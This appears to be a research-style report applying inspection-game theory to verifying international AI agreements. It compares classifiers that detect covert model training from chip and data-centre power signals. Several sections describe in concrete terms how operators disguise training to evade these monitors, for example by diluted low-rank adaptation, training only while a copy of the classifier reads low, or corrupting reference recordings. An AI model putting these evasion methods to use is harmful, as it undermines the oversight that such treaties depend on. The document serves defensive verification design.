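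In one model, one state may arm in secret and another may respond with war, sanctions or an arms build-up. The first state can open itself to monitoring, which makes its arming easier to detect, and there are no false alarms. An agreement has to meet two requirements. The *transparency requirement* is a minimum chance of detection, high enough to make secret arming unattractive. The *security requirement* is a maximum level of openness, beyond which the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

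Openness can make the inspected state less secure by changing the payoffs from conflict. As that state becomes more open, the inspecting state can expect to do at least as well in a conflict as before, and the inspected state no better. For example, suppose peace is worth 100, to be divided between the two states. The inspected state could get 40 by expelling the inspectors and arming, and the inspecting state could get 50 by starting a conflict. Together they need at least 90, so a peaceful division can satisfy both. If thorough inspections raise the inspecting state's payoff from conflict to 65, the two states need at least 105, and no division can satisfy both.

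If inspections burden a state equally whether it complies or cheats, the burden appears on both sides of the deterrence condition and cancels out. It still affects whether the state signs the treaty or lets the inspectors in. A test may therefore be accurate enough to deter every member of a treaty but so intrusive that no state joins.

Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections did not harm the inspected state's security, some agreement would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat, because that state could allow more access until the chance of detection was high enough. The harm matters most when the forbidden activity resembles a permitted one, since the inspector then has to look more closely, and when the sites contain other secrets. A data centre could have both features if it runs permitted and forbidden work on the same chips and holds military or commercial data.

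Coe and Vaynman support the argument with three historical cases. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to Iraq's belief that the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. That belief is a concrete reason for a state to refuse to open its facilities, which Jelnov and colleagues assumed in their model. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared German rearmament. The great powers agreed to limit large warships, which they could count through espionage. During the Cold War, most agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor without the other's help.

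The arms races in these cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, but that figure doesn't show how much of the spending resulted from the security risks of inspections. The cases are better evidence that governments worried about intrusive inspections and that these worries influenced which agreements they made.

### Testing the equilibrium with students

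Even when a penalty is certain and immediate, the simplest inspection game predicts that raising it will reduce inspections and leave the violation rate unchanged. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, tested this prediction with 196 subjects. According to the slides for an earlier talk, *Crime and Punishment* (Rauhut 2006), he drew them at random from a pool of 692 students at the University of Leipzig.

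The experiment in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker 2009) began with a quiz in which students earned money. Half of them then became inspectees, who could steal from one another, and the other half became inspectors. In each of 30 rounds, the computer formed new groups of two inspectees and two inspectors, with each inspector responsible for one inspectee. A theft took 10 points from the victim and gave the thief 5. Inspectors spent 5 points on each inspection, which was always accurate, and received 10 points if it uncovered a theft.

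The fine for a detected theft was 6 points in one half of the session and 25 in the other. To separate the effect of the fine from that of experience, the researchers began half of the sessions with the light fine and half with the heavy one. Since a caught thief kept the 5 points, the net penalty was b = 1 or b = 20, with d = 5. The table compares the equilibrium with the changes that Rauhut estimated in the preliminary analysis for his 2006 talk.

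| | Predicted, light fine | Predicted, heavy fine | Predicted change | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft rate | 50% | 50% | none | −21 percentage points |
| Inspection rate | 83% | 20% | −63 percentage points | −15 percentage points |

The heavier fine reduced inspections, but by much less than the theory predicted, and it also reduced theft. Rauhut and Junker found both effects statistically significant.

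Rauhut attributes the result to inspectors reacting too little to the size of the fine and thieves adapting to them. Suppose inspectors check half the time whatever the fine. A theft is then worth 5 − 0.5 × 6 = 2 points on average under the light fine and 5 − 0.5 × 25 = −7.5 under the heavy one, so it makes sense to steal less when the fine is heavy. Inspectors who don't check less often when the fine is heavier have much the same effect as inspectors who committed to a fixed rate in advance.

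Rauhut and Junker attribute this to limited rationality. They simulated the experiment with artificial players who misjudged what the others were doing or sometimes acted at random, and concluded that both kinds of error influenced the students. But the inspectors also had little reason to pay attention. A point was worth 10 cents to an inspectee and only 2 cents to an inspector. If 70% of inspectees were stealing, inspecting earned an inspector only 2 points (4 cents) more per round than doing nothing.

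Behaviour may not have settled by the end either. In Rauhut's preliminary analysis, theft rose over time in the sessions that began with the light fine. His 2009 paper also reports that people learned only slowly, so they might have reached the equilibrium with more time.

### Rewards for inspectors and for compliance

*Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) examines inspectors' incentives. In equilibrium, paying inspectors more for each violation they catch should reduce violations without increasing inspections.

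A bonus for compliance can have the opposite effect if the inspector pays it. In the simplest game, with d = 1, b = 4, k = 1, a = 2 and c = 12, the inspectee violates 10% of the time. Suppose the inspector must pay 1 whenever an inspection finds that the inspectee has complied. Inspections then become more expensive, and the violation probability rises to

(1 + 1)/(12 − 2 + 1) = 18%.

If somebody else pays the bonus, the violation probability stays at 10% and inspections fall from 20% to 17%. But if the inspector has committed to a fixed inspection rate, the bonus makes compliance more attractive, just as a heavier penalty would.

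Many treaties reward compliance, for example with trade benefits, and withdrawing a reward may be easier than imposing a punishment. In the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar, the strategic arms treaty that the Soviet Union wanted served as a reward that could be withheld. A treaty could pay rewards for compliance from a common fund so that they do not discourage inspections.

### From students to states

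The students knew exactly what the fine was, and the computer always imposed it. In *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (Feess, Schramm and Wohlschlegel, 2014), subjects acting as judges decided whether to punish a suspect on uncertain evidence, which is closer to a government's position after an alarm. They were less likely to punish when the fine was large and the evidence uncertain, and they worried far more about punishing the innocent than about letting the guilty go free.

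If governments behave the same way, heavier penalties will deter less than the deterrence condition implies. With d = 1, raising the penalty h from 4 to 9 halves the required value of (1−β)R from 20% to 10%. But if the heavier penalty also halves R, the chance of a response, the required detection probability 1−β does not change.

States differ from students in too many ways for the percentages to apply to them. A government can employ analysts to work out its best strategy, which might bring it closer to the equilibrium, but it has much less opportunity to learn by trial and error. The students played 30 rounds against changing opponents, while the United States and the Soviet Union faced the same rival for decades and argued over a single radar for six years. Rauhut's inspectors also earned money from the thefts they uncovered, so unlike most parties to a treaty, they had reason to hope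 for violations.

The inspectors' slow reaction may be more relevant to states than the theft rates are. Governments could also react slowly for institutional reasons, such as the fixed frequency of IAEA visits. A heavier penalty could then deter violations even if everyone were perfectly rational. The experiment doesn't show whether states would choose to punish a violation, because its inspectors had no choice about imposing the fine.

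## How accurately AI workload classifiers detect disguised training

To apply the deterrence condition to AI chips, an inspector needs to know how often a classifier flags permitted work and how often it catches disguised training. Four studies from 2026 estimate these rates, including those by Rahman and Tajdari and by Gargiulo and Kulp. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a probe like Gargiulo and Kulp's but fitted the detector only to permitted work, with no examples of training. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter measuring a whole data centre's power draw.

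| Study | Signal | Hardware | Sample | What the detector judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari, June | nine built-in readings, once a second | nine models of Nvidia chip | 1,404 runs, about 117 chip-hours | 30-second windows |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, September | current in the power cable | one Nvidia H200 | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised recordings | 5-second recordings |
| Kimpson and colleagues, October | power draw of a data centre | none (simulation) | 200 traces of each kind per test, plus day-long runs | 5-minute windows and whole days |
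| Kimpson, November | current in the power cable | one Nvidia H200 | 62 runs, 23.4 hours | 5-second windows and hidden episodes |

### Average accuracy, known disguises and new disguises

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 867 training runs, 352 inference runs and 185 runs of other work, such as scientific computing and video processing. They disguised the training in 421 of the runs. They cut the recordings into 26,496 overlapping windows, fitted the classifier to some runs and tested it on others. The classifier's 98.2% accuracy, 98.9% detection rate and 3.1% false alarm rate are for individual windows.

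This test covered almost all the runs, so the 98.2% includes disguised training. However, the classifier had usually been fitted to other runs that used the same disguise. To test it on new disguises, the researchers sorted the disguises into 20 families. They then left out one family at a time, fitted the classifier to the remaining runs, and tested whether it could detect the family they had left out.

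| Test by Rahman and Tajdari | Training detected |
|---|---|
| All runs, including disguised ones | 98.9% |
| Disguises the classifier has already learned from | 100% |
| New disguises, average of 20 families | 92.2% |
| New disguises, lowest family designed without inside knowledge of the classifier | 59.1% |
| New disguises, lowest of all 20 families | 42.6% |

Training on disguised workloads greatly improved detection. A classifier trained only on undisguised workloads missed one family of disguises completely, while a classifier trained on other disguises caught that family 80% of the time. But detection was still below 90% for five of the 20 families when the classifier had not been trained on them.

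### Which figure estimates the worst case

The operator chooses the disguise, so the best guide to the relevant β is the lowest detection rate for a disguise absent from the data used to fit the classifier. In Rahman and Tajdari's study that rate is 42.6%, so β is about 57%.

The 100% figure for known disguises is the wrong one to use because an operator has no reason to choose a disguise that the inspector has already studied. The 92.2% average would be right for an operator who picked one of the 20 families at random, regardless of the risk of getting caught.

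Leaving aside sampling error, this classifier's worst-case detection probability is at most 42.6%, and it could be lower because better disguises may exist. The figure is also an average over three variants of the same disguise. Unless the classifier caught all three equally often, it detected at least one of them less than 42.6% of the time.

The classifier outputs a probability that the chip is training a model, so the inspector could detect more disguised training by lowering the alarm threshold and accepting more false alarms. A better classifier might also detect more.

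Tests with several chips were more encouraging for inspectors. Rahman and Tajdari tried four families of disguise that spread training across up to eight chips, and the classifier caught at least 99.6% of this training even when the family was new. These tests may be more relevant to a treaty than those on a single chip, because large AI models need many chips. But the researchers designed the four families without using inside knowledge of the classifier, and a large training run uses far more than eight chips. The tests therefore don't establish that the worst case is better on a large cluster.

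### New disguises and new AI models

Gargiulo and Kulp's 97% accuracy measures something different from Rahman and Tajdari's 98.2%. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier sorts recordings into training, inference and work unrelated to AI. They tested it on families of AI models that were not in its training data, but the 930 recordings used to calculate the 97% include no disguised training.

They applied four disguises to each of 17 AI models and recorded each combination ten times, for a total of 680 disguised recordings. When they fitted the classifier to three disguises and tested it on the one left out, it caught at least 99% of the training for three of the four disguises. The next table shows the results for the remaining disguise, which was the hardest to detect. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals for the average over the 17 models.

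| What the classifier had learned from | Detection of the hardest disguise | With an additional rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work only | 30–74% | 90–100% |
| Ordinary work and the other three disguises | 48–88% | 98–100% |
| All four disguises, but not the AI model under test | 86–100% | 100% |

The classifier had more trouble with a new disguise than with a new AI model. An inspector therefore gains more from studying new disguises than from recording more models with the disguises it already knows.

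The middle row is the relevant one for estimating β, and its first range suggests a detection probability between 48% and 88%. A cautious inspector would use 48%, but that is a lower limit on the average across the 17 models, so detection could be less likely for a particular model.

The 98% in the last column is not a good substitute, because Gargiulo and Kulp designed the additional rule to catch this disguise after seeing how it escaped the classifier. They set the rule's threshold using only ordinary recordings, but the 98% still describes an inspector who has already seen the disguise and responded to it. The rule might also work against other disguises, since it relies on a physical trace of training rather than anything specific to one model. Showing this would require a test against a disguise invented after the rule.

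Gargiulo and Kulp chose the rule's threshold so that the rule would cause no additional false alarms on the recordings they used to set it. On other recordings, the rule raised the false-alarm probability by 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points, depending on the version of the classifier.

### When the operator knows the classifier

In most of Rahman and Tajdari's tests, the disguises did not exploit the classifier's inner workings. In the last of five rounds, however, they let the attacking side examine the current classifier in detail, and some of the resulting disguises reduced detection to 6% before the defending side could respond.

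The defending side then learned from these disguises and caught all of them. To test the defences against a new disguise designed with inside knowledge, the researchers again left out one family at a time. Detection was 87% for one of the two families and 42.6%, the figure given above, for the other.

The 42.6% figure applies when the operator knows an earlier version of the classifier and the inspector has since updated it and learned from a related disguise. An operator who has the current version may do much better. Rahman and Tajdari consider such access a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier.

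However, if an inspector published its full classifier, as in Avenhaus and Okada's leadership model, the operator would have the current version, and 6% would be a better estimate of worst-case detection than 42.6%. Inspectors could instead publish only the error rates, but keeping the classifier secret makes it harder for outsiders to find weaknesses before an operator does. Rahman and Tajdari favour openness at the research stage and have invited others to attack their classifier and publish what they find.

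The scenario might also become less damaging as the classifier learns from such attacks. Five rounds are too few to tell whether it would eventually become hard to fool in general, or whether an operator with inside knowledge could always find another way to evade it. Rahman and Tajdari leave this question to further research.

### False alarms depend on the permitted work

The false-alarm probability is also an average, and it depends on what compliant operators do with their chips. Rahman and Tajdari's figure of 3.1% comes from the inference and other work they chose to run. They note that their recordings leave out some common data-centre uses, including inference for many users at once and large-scale data processing. The false-alarm rate could be higher or lower for these uses.

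Gargiulo and Kulp's 97% accuracy figure is consistent with a false-alarm probability anywhere from zero to about 7.5%. Before rounding, the accuracy is 96.6%, so the classifier misjudged about 32 of the 930 recordings. The lower limit assumes that none of these errors were false alarms, and the upper limit assumes that all of them were, among the 420 recordings that contain no training.

Kimpson found a much larger problem after rebuilding two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier from the published data and testing both on new recordings of permitted work and hidden training. Inference has two stages, in which the model first reads the user's prompt and then generates an answer.

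| Kimpson's recordings | Version fitted to ordinary work | Version that had also learned from disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted: reading prompts | 2.4% flagged as training | 100% flagged as training |
| Permitted: generating answers | 0% flagged | 0% flagged |
| Hidden training, hardest of three runs | 0% detected | 100% detected |

After learning from disguised examples, the classifier caught the hidden training, but it also flagged every recording of a model reading prompts. An operator with many users would therefore trigger constant false alarms.

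This comparison shows that a classifier with a good average record can fail completely on a particular kind of permitted work. As with Cogswell and Huber's submarine detectors, an inspector who promises a maximum false-alarm rate must meet it even for the compliant behaviour that looks most suspicious. The comparison is not a fair measure of the original classifier's accuracy, because Kimpson's equipment filtered the signal differently and the rebuilt version reached only 91% accuracy on Gargiulo and Kulp's own recordings.

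Using a classifier on a new chip model seems to be less of a problem, at least for ordinary workloads. When Rahman and Tajdari fitted their classifier to eight chip models and tested it on the ninth, it was more than 99% accurate in every case.

### A detector that learns only permitted work

A detector built without examples of disguised workloads cannot become too specialised in the disguises its designers thought of. Kimpson tested such a detector. The operator first declares everything it will run, and the inspector records this permitted work on the operator's own chips. A program then flags anything that looks different from these recordings, called the *reference*.

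Kimpson's reference covered both stages of inference and an idle chip. The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. On a separate test day, it wrongly flagged 0.6% of windows when the chip was generating answers and 0.1% when the chip was idle.

For continuous monitoring, Kimpson used a stricter rule, under which an alarm starts only when the program flags three of five consecutive windows. The test day contained 188 complete episodes of training hidden among inference, lasting from about five seconds to four minutes. The monitor detected all of them, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

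The perfect score is less conclusive than it sounds. Kimpson counted 47 episodes as caught because an earlier alarm was still active when they began. Even if all 188 episodes were independent trials, the result would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to 1.6% at 95% confidence. More importantly, every episode used the same kind of disguise, and none of the disguises in the study adapted to the detector. Kimpson did not test the kind of disguise that had worked best in the two earlier studies. One of the hidden runs in the wider study scored just above the alarm threshold, so an operator who knew the program might need to change little to escape it.

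There is also little data on false alarms. The chip was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours, and the single false alarm came during that time. It was generating answers for only about 29 minutes. The absence of false alarms in that period is compatible with a true rate as high as 6.3 an hour, again at 95% confidence. The test day included no permitted reading of prompts, which had caused the rebuilt classifier so much trouble, so there is no independent estimate of the false-alarm rate for that work.

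An alarm from this program means the chip is doing something the operator did not declare, which may not be training. When Kimpson ran undeclared work unrelated to AI, the alarm was on 99.8% of the time. These would be false alarms under a treaty that bans only training. They would be correct if the treaty required operators to declare all their work, but the inspector would still have to investigate before accusing anyone of training a model.

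### Corrupted reference recordings

The accuracy of this kind of detector depends on its reference, which the inspector records on chips that the operator controls. Some mistakes in the reference are easy to notice. When Kimpson left out idle time, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, so an inspector would soon realise that something was wrong.

Other mistakes produce no warning. In one test, Kimpson used idle time to set the alarm threshold but left it out of the recordings from which the program learned what permitted work looks like. The monitor then missed all 188 hidden episodes, but appeared to work perfectly because it raised no alarms over permitted work.

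A dishonest operator could cause a similar failure by training a model while the inspector records the reference. Kimpson found that a small share of training in the recordings could make the monitor miss some hidden training, with no rise in the false-alarm rate to reveal the problem. In inspection-game terms, the operator then influences the inspector's test as well as choosing its own method of violation.

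Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings under conditions that prevent the operator from training. They should also record on several days, because a reference from a single session wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. Inspectors can then occasionally test the monitor by running some training themselves. The monitor that missed all 188 episodes flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training, so a single test would have exposed it.

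However, a monitor can pass this check and still miss disguised training. In one of Kimpson's tests with a corrupted reference, the monitor flagged more than 99% of ordinary training but none of a hidden run. The training used for the check has to resemble permitted work as closely as the disguised training does, so the inspector still needs to know something about disguises.

### From single windows to whole training runs

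The deterrence condition uses the chances of an alarm over the whole inspection period, while most of the figures above are for windows of a few seconds. A day contains 2,880 windows of 30 seconds, so at Rahman and Tajdari's false-alarm rate, a single chip doing only permitted work would produce about 88 flagged windows. An inspector therefore has to combine many windows before raising an alarm.

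Combining windows should also help to catch disguised training, but less than it would if each window were an independent trial. In that case, a disguise that escaped detection in 73% of windows would have about a 0.2% chance of escaping in 20 windows in a row. Because the windows come from the same operator using the same disguise, a run that escapes once is likely to escape again.

When many chips train a model together, they alternate about once a second between computing and exchanging results. This makes the data centre's power draw rise and fall in a rhythm that ordinary inference lacks. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulation, a program that tracks this rhythm detected at least 96% of five-minute windows of training when the operator wasn't trying to hide it, with a false-alarm probability of 1%. The power meter needs to take only two readings a second, far fewer than probes on individual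 chips take.

The researchers then tried eight disguises in 46 settings, assuming that the operator knows the detector and its threshold. Detection stayed at 95% or higher in 43 of the settings. Only one kind of disguise hid more than a quarter of the windows. The table shows the results for two versions of that disguise when the program combined all the evidence from a day, with an intended false-alarm probability of 0.1% per run.

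| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute windows that escape detection | 55% | 73% |
| Runs caught within an hour | 68% | 44% |
| Runs caught within six hours | 100% | 75% |
| Runs caught within a day | 100% | 87% |
| Additional computing needed for the same result | 267% | 93% |

Out of 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, three produced a false alarm, which is consistent with the intended rate.

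The 87% is also an average, taken over 200 simulated runs with randomly drawn characteristics. The disguise worked far better for some runs than for others. For 25 of them, the evidence did not build up over time, so this test would not have caught them however long it continued. An operator who could give a run the same characteristics as those 25 would face a detection probability much lower than 87%. The worst-case figure for a whole run therefore has to allow for the operator's choice of both the run's characteristics and the disguise.

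### What concealment costs

Even a disguise that works may slow training too much to be worth using. With the 93% increase in training time shown in the last table, a run planned for six months would take almost a year on the same chips, giving the inspector more time to find it by other means. The delay also reduces the operator's gain d, and therefore the detection probability needed for deterrence.

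Gargiulo and Kulp also found that their disguises slowed training by 28% to 69% compared with undisguised training of the same AI model. A run would therefore take about 1.4 times as long with the smallest slowdown and more than three times as long with the largest.

These estimates come from small experiments. Kimpson and colleagues measured the additional computing by training a language model with 30 million parameters on one chip. When they adjusted the training settings to suit the disguise, the additional computing for the second version fell from 93% to 81%. A developer with more resources might reduce it further, and nobody has measured it for a large modern model.

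The detection rates for whole data centres are less certain than those for single chips because they rest entirely on simulated power. Kimpson and colleagues based the training part of the simulation on published measurements, but they had to build the inference part themselves and have not checked it against a real facility. Some permitted work, such as large batches of inference that chips process together, may also have a steady rhythm and would then trigger false alarms. The program detects a rhythm and does not measure the amount of computing. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham found that power draw alone sets only a weak limit on the amount of hidden computing. A treaty that allows small training runs and bans large ones would therefore need other evidence to tell them apart.

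## Deriving an accuracy target for a workload classifier

Researchers who build workload classifiers usually choose their alarm thresholds by convention. Kimpson set the threshold so that 5% of the permitted windows used for calibration would exceed it. Kimpson and colleagues allowed false alarms in 1% of five-minute windows and 0.1% of day-long runs. Rahman and Tajdari leave the threshold to the user, noting that a regulator looking for secret training might accept more false alarms than a cloud company that does not want to bother its customers.

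No published study appears to have derived such a target from an inspection game. Gan comes closest, deriving a required detection probability of 32% from the payoffs of two countries, but monitoring in that model never produces false findings. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, ends its analysis at detection and does not specify what response would deter a violation.

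The derivation below is an illustration. Its payoffs are assumptions, and a real inspector would have to replace them.

### Defining the violation and the payoffs

The violation here is a whole training campaign, because a treaty is unlikely to forbid 30 seconds of training. Scher and Thiergart use a limit on the computing spent on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, as a proxy for danger. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* concentrates on work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. In this example, an operator declares a site with 100,000 chips for inference only but secretly uses 10,000 of them to train a model for six months. Governments need two months to respond, so the response window, within which the training must be detected, is four months, or 120 days. Both α and 1−β refer to the whole site over those 120 days.

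Let the penalty b be 1 and the loss from a false alarm f be 0.5. The gain d is harder to choose. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests estimating how much the first country to break an agreement would raise its chance of winning the AI race. If winning is worth 20 times the penalty, a campaign that raises this chance by 20 percentage points has a gain of 4. One that raises it by 2.3 points has a gain of about 0.47, which matches the ratio of gain to penalty in Gan's example.

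Without false alarms, deterrence requires a detection probability of 0.47/1.47, or 32%, for the weaker temptation and 4/5, or 80%, for the stronger one. The table compares both requirements with measured detection rates, as if each rate applied to a whole campaign, and its third column ignores false alarms.

| Measured detection | Rate | Largest gain deterred (b = 1) | Meets 32% | Meets 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
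| Rahman and Tajdari, all workloads | 98.9% | 90 | yes | yes |
| Same study, disguises across several chips | 99.6% | 249 | yes | yes |
| Same study, hardest new disguise | 42.6% | 0.74 | yes | no |
| Same study, disguise built against the current classifier | 6% | 0.06 | no | no |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, hardest new disguise, low estimate | 48% | 0.92 | yes | no |
| Same study, after adding a rule against that disguise | 98% | 49 | yes | yes |
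| Kimpson and colleagues, strongest disguise, one day | 87% | 6.7 | yes | yes |

Given the worst-case figures for single chips, the classifiers would deter a weakly tempted operator that did not have the current classifier, but not a strongly tempted one.

The relevant row depends on how the treaty defines a violation. In both single-chip studies, the disguise that was hardest to detect was diluted low-rank adaptation, which mixes inference with brief updates to a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that this restricts what the training can achieve. It would be better suited to adjusting an existing model than to building one from scratch. If the treaty covers only new models, the lowest detection rate in Rahman and Tajdari's study rises from 42.6% to 59.1%, which is still too low to deter an operator facing the stronger temptation.

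### From single windows to a campaign

If each day gives the inspector an independent chance p of catching the campaign, the chance of catching it within n days is

1 − (1−p)^n.

If instead a disguise that works once works every time, further days do not raise the chance of detection. The table compares these two assumptions for a classifier that catches 1% of attempts on the first day.

| Days of monitoring | Every day is an independent chance | A disguise that works once always works |
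|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 30 | 26% | 1% |
| 69 | 50% | 1% |
| 120 | 70% | 1% |

If detections are independent from day to day, a daily detection probability of 1.33% would be enough to reach 80% within the 120-day response window, and 0.32% would be enough to reach 32%. But false alarms accumulate in the same way. A classifier with a 1% daily false-alarm probability would flag 70% of compliant sites within the window. If its daily detection probability were also 1%, it would be useless, because it would flag violators and compliant sites at the same rate. Keeping α at 1% over the whole window would require a daily false-alarm probability of at most 0.008%, or about one false alarm per compliant site every 33 years.

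In the simulated data centres of Kimpson and colleagues, detections in successive time windows were far from independent. The strongest disguise varied the amount of work in each training step, and the program flagged an average of 27% of the five-minute windows containing training disguised this way. If the windows had been independent, six hours of such training would have produced about 19 flagged windows, against fewer than one for permitted work, and the inspector would have caught practically every run, rather than the 75% caught in the simulation.

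The difference arises because each run kept the same rhythm all day. The program flagged 1% of windows of permitted work and only 1–7% of windows for runs with roughly 0.9 to 1.3 training steps a second. If the program flags a hidden run no more often than permitted work, evidence of the run never accumulates. The rhythm depends partly on the size of the model and how the developer divides it among chips, so an operator has some control over the rhythm.

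### Why an adaptive operator gets the same result every day

An operator that can test its disguise in advance will do so before starting a six-month campaign. In the last round of Rahman and Tajdari's experiments, the attackers ran a copy of the classifier alongside the training. They trained only while the copy's estimated probability of training was below 30%, and switched to other work when it rose. They also considered placing four seconds of training across the boundary between two five-second windows, so that training would take up less than half of each.

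Such an operator selects the conditions under which the classifier fails and will keep using them, so the inspector should not count every window, or even every day, as a new chance to catch the disguise. If the 42.6% figure applied independently to each 30-second window, the inspector would be almost certain to catch the disguise within ten minutes. But the figure could also mean that the classifier always catches some variants of the disguise and never catches others. An operator that had found a variant the classifier never catches would then escape detection for the whole campaign.

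New chances come from changes that the operator cannot rehearse. Suppose the inspector keeps its classifier secret and updates it every month with newly invented disguises. If each update has a one-in-three chance of exposing the operator's disguise, four updates within the response window raise the detection probability to

1 − (2/3)^4 = 80%.

The relevant number of trials is then four, although the window contains more than 345,000 periods of 30 seconds. If the inspector has kept the earlier recordings, it can apply each update to them, and the operator can no longer change how it disguised the recorded work. The four updates may not be fully independent, because a disguise that has survived three of them is probably a good one.

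An operator may also make a mistake that gives the inspector another chance to detect a violation, such as restarting a large training run without the disguise after a crash. But nobody has measured how often this would happen under a treaty, so it is safer to set the target without counting on such mistakes.

### Setting the false-alarm budget

Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on one chip, or about 2.7 a day. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day if the inspector treated each chip separately. Even if the true rate were a hundred times lower, the inspector would face about 2,700 a day.

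The false-alarm budget has to start from the number of false accusations the treaty can survive. Suppose an inspectorate watches 30 sites and can tolerate about one false alarm a year among them. Each site has three 120-day response windows a year, which makes 90 windows across all the sites, so the false-alarm probability can be about 1% per window. At Kimpson's rate, the example site would produce about 33 million alarms in one window, while the budget allows an average of 0.01.

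The deterrence condition alone would permit many more false alarms. Raising the false-alarm rate α from 0 to 1% raises the two requirements only from 31.8% to 32.2% and from 80% to 80.1%. The limit is tighter because false alarms add to the inspectors' workload and because governments will stop believing alarms when most parties comply.

Requiring persistence can reduce false alarms. Kimpson's monitor, for example, used a rule of three flagged windows in five. The next table shows the effect of that rule if the windows are independent.

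| Chance of flagging one window | Chance of flagging at least three of five |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.001% |
| 3.1% | 0.03% |
| 20% | 5.8% |
| 42.6% | 36% |
| 60% | 68% |
| 90% | 99% |

The rule lowers every rate below 50% and raises every rate above 50%. It greatly reduces false alarms, and it improves detection if the classifier catches most windows of hidden training. But it reduces detection of a disguise that the classifier catches 42.6% of the time. The choice of rule made little difference in Kimpson's data. Rules ranging from two of three windows to five of five each caught all 188 hidden episodes, with at most two false alarms while the chip was generating answers and at most four while it was idle.

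The inspector can also assess the chips together and raise an alarm only when an unusual number of them look suspicious at once. In a footnote, Kimpson and colleagues explain why this helps when one power meter covers a whole site. The signal from chips that train in step grows in proportion to the number of chips, while the noise from independent disturbances grows roughly with the square root of that number.

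The same reasoning applies to counting flagged chips. With Rahman and Tajdari's false-alarm rate of 3.1% per window, the classifier would flag about 3,060 of the 100,000 chips at any moment if all were doing permitted work. If the chips' errors are independent, this number would usually vary by only about 55 either way. A hidden campaign on 10,000 chips, whose disguise the classifier catches 42.6% of the time, would raise the count by almost 4,000. An alarm set at a total of 4,000 flagged chips would then catch the campaign with almost no false alarms. A run on 100 chips would raise the count by only about 40, too few to distinguish from normal variation, which is acceptable if the treaty bans only large runs.

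This calculation fails if the classifier's errors on different chips are correlated. If all 10,000 chips used a variant of the disguise that the classifier always misses, the campaign would add no flags. Permitted work can also change on many chips at once. With a classifier that flags all reading of prompts, as one did in Kimpson's tests, a busy hour in which an extra 5% of the chips read prompts would add about 5,000 flags, more than the whole campaign would. To keep α at 1%, the inspector would have to know how much the mix of permitted work normally varies, and that variation may matter more than the classifier's error rate on a single chip.

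Requiring unusual readings to persist for days, in addition to pooling, helps because a surge in demand passes while the campaign continues for months. Waiting for ten consecutive days of unusual readings would use only a twelfth of the response window. This requirement would not help if the operator permanently changed its service, for example to one whose users submit much longer documents. The operator would have to declare such changes, and the inspector would have to record the new work before relying on the monitor again.

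Kimpson and colleagues' method limits the chance of a false alarm without requiring the inspector to decide in advance how long to watch. Their program compares each five-minute window with 5,000 windows of permitted work and converts the result into a multiplier. A window more suspicious than 99% of permitted ones gets a multiplier of 5, while a typical permitted window gets about 0.7. The inspector raises an alarm when the product of all the multipliers exceeds 1,000. Because the multipliers average no more than 1 when the inspected party complies, the chance of a false alarm stays below 0.1% however long the inspector watches.

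Two windows that are each more suspicious than all 5,000 permitted ones are enough to trigger an alarm. The guarantee on false alarms assumes that unusual windows of permitted work occur independently. Kimpson and colleagues warn that a persistent background over several weeks could violate this assumption at a real facility, so an inspector would need to calibrate the test there.

### Including the cost of concealment

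Suppose a disguise costs the operator an additional amount z, whether or not the inspector catches the campaign. The gain falls to d − z and the loss from getting caught rises to b + z, so their sum does not change. The campaign is not worthwhile with that disguise if

1−β ≥ (d − z + fα)/(b + d).

Each disguise therefore has its own required detection probability, which is lower for more expensive disguises. These probabilities are approximate, because an operator caught early avoids part of the extra cost.

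Suppose the computing for an undisguised campaign costs the strongly tempted operator 1, the same as the penalty, and the gain of 4 is net of this cost. A disguise that needs 50% more computing then costs an additional 0.5. The next table applies this calculation to four disguises, with α = 1%. For Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises, the extra chip time is calculated from the smallest slowdown they measured for each.

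| Disguise | Extra computing | Required detection | Estimated detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer update split into small pieces | 39% | 72% | 100% of recordings |
| Diluted low-rank adaptation | 51% | 70% | 48–88% of recordings, or at least 98% with the added rule |
| Varied work per step, strongest version with tuned training settings | 81% | 64% | 87% of runs in a day |
| Varied work per step, most expensive version | 267% | 27% | 100% of runs in six hours |

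At 48% detection, the operator would still gain 4 − 0.51 − 5 × 0.48 = 1.09 from diluted low-rank adaptation, and so would use it. With the added rule and 98% detection, the operator would lose 1.41. With the strongest version of varied work, an operator would lose 1.16 at the average detection rate, but one whose rhythm almost always escapes detection would gain about 3.2. Concealment costs alone therefore do not deter the strongly tempted operator.

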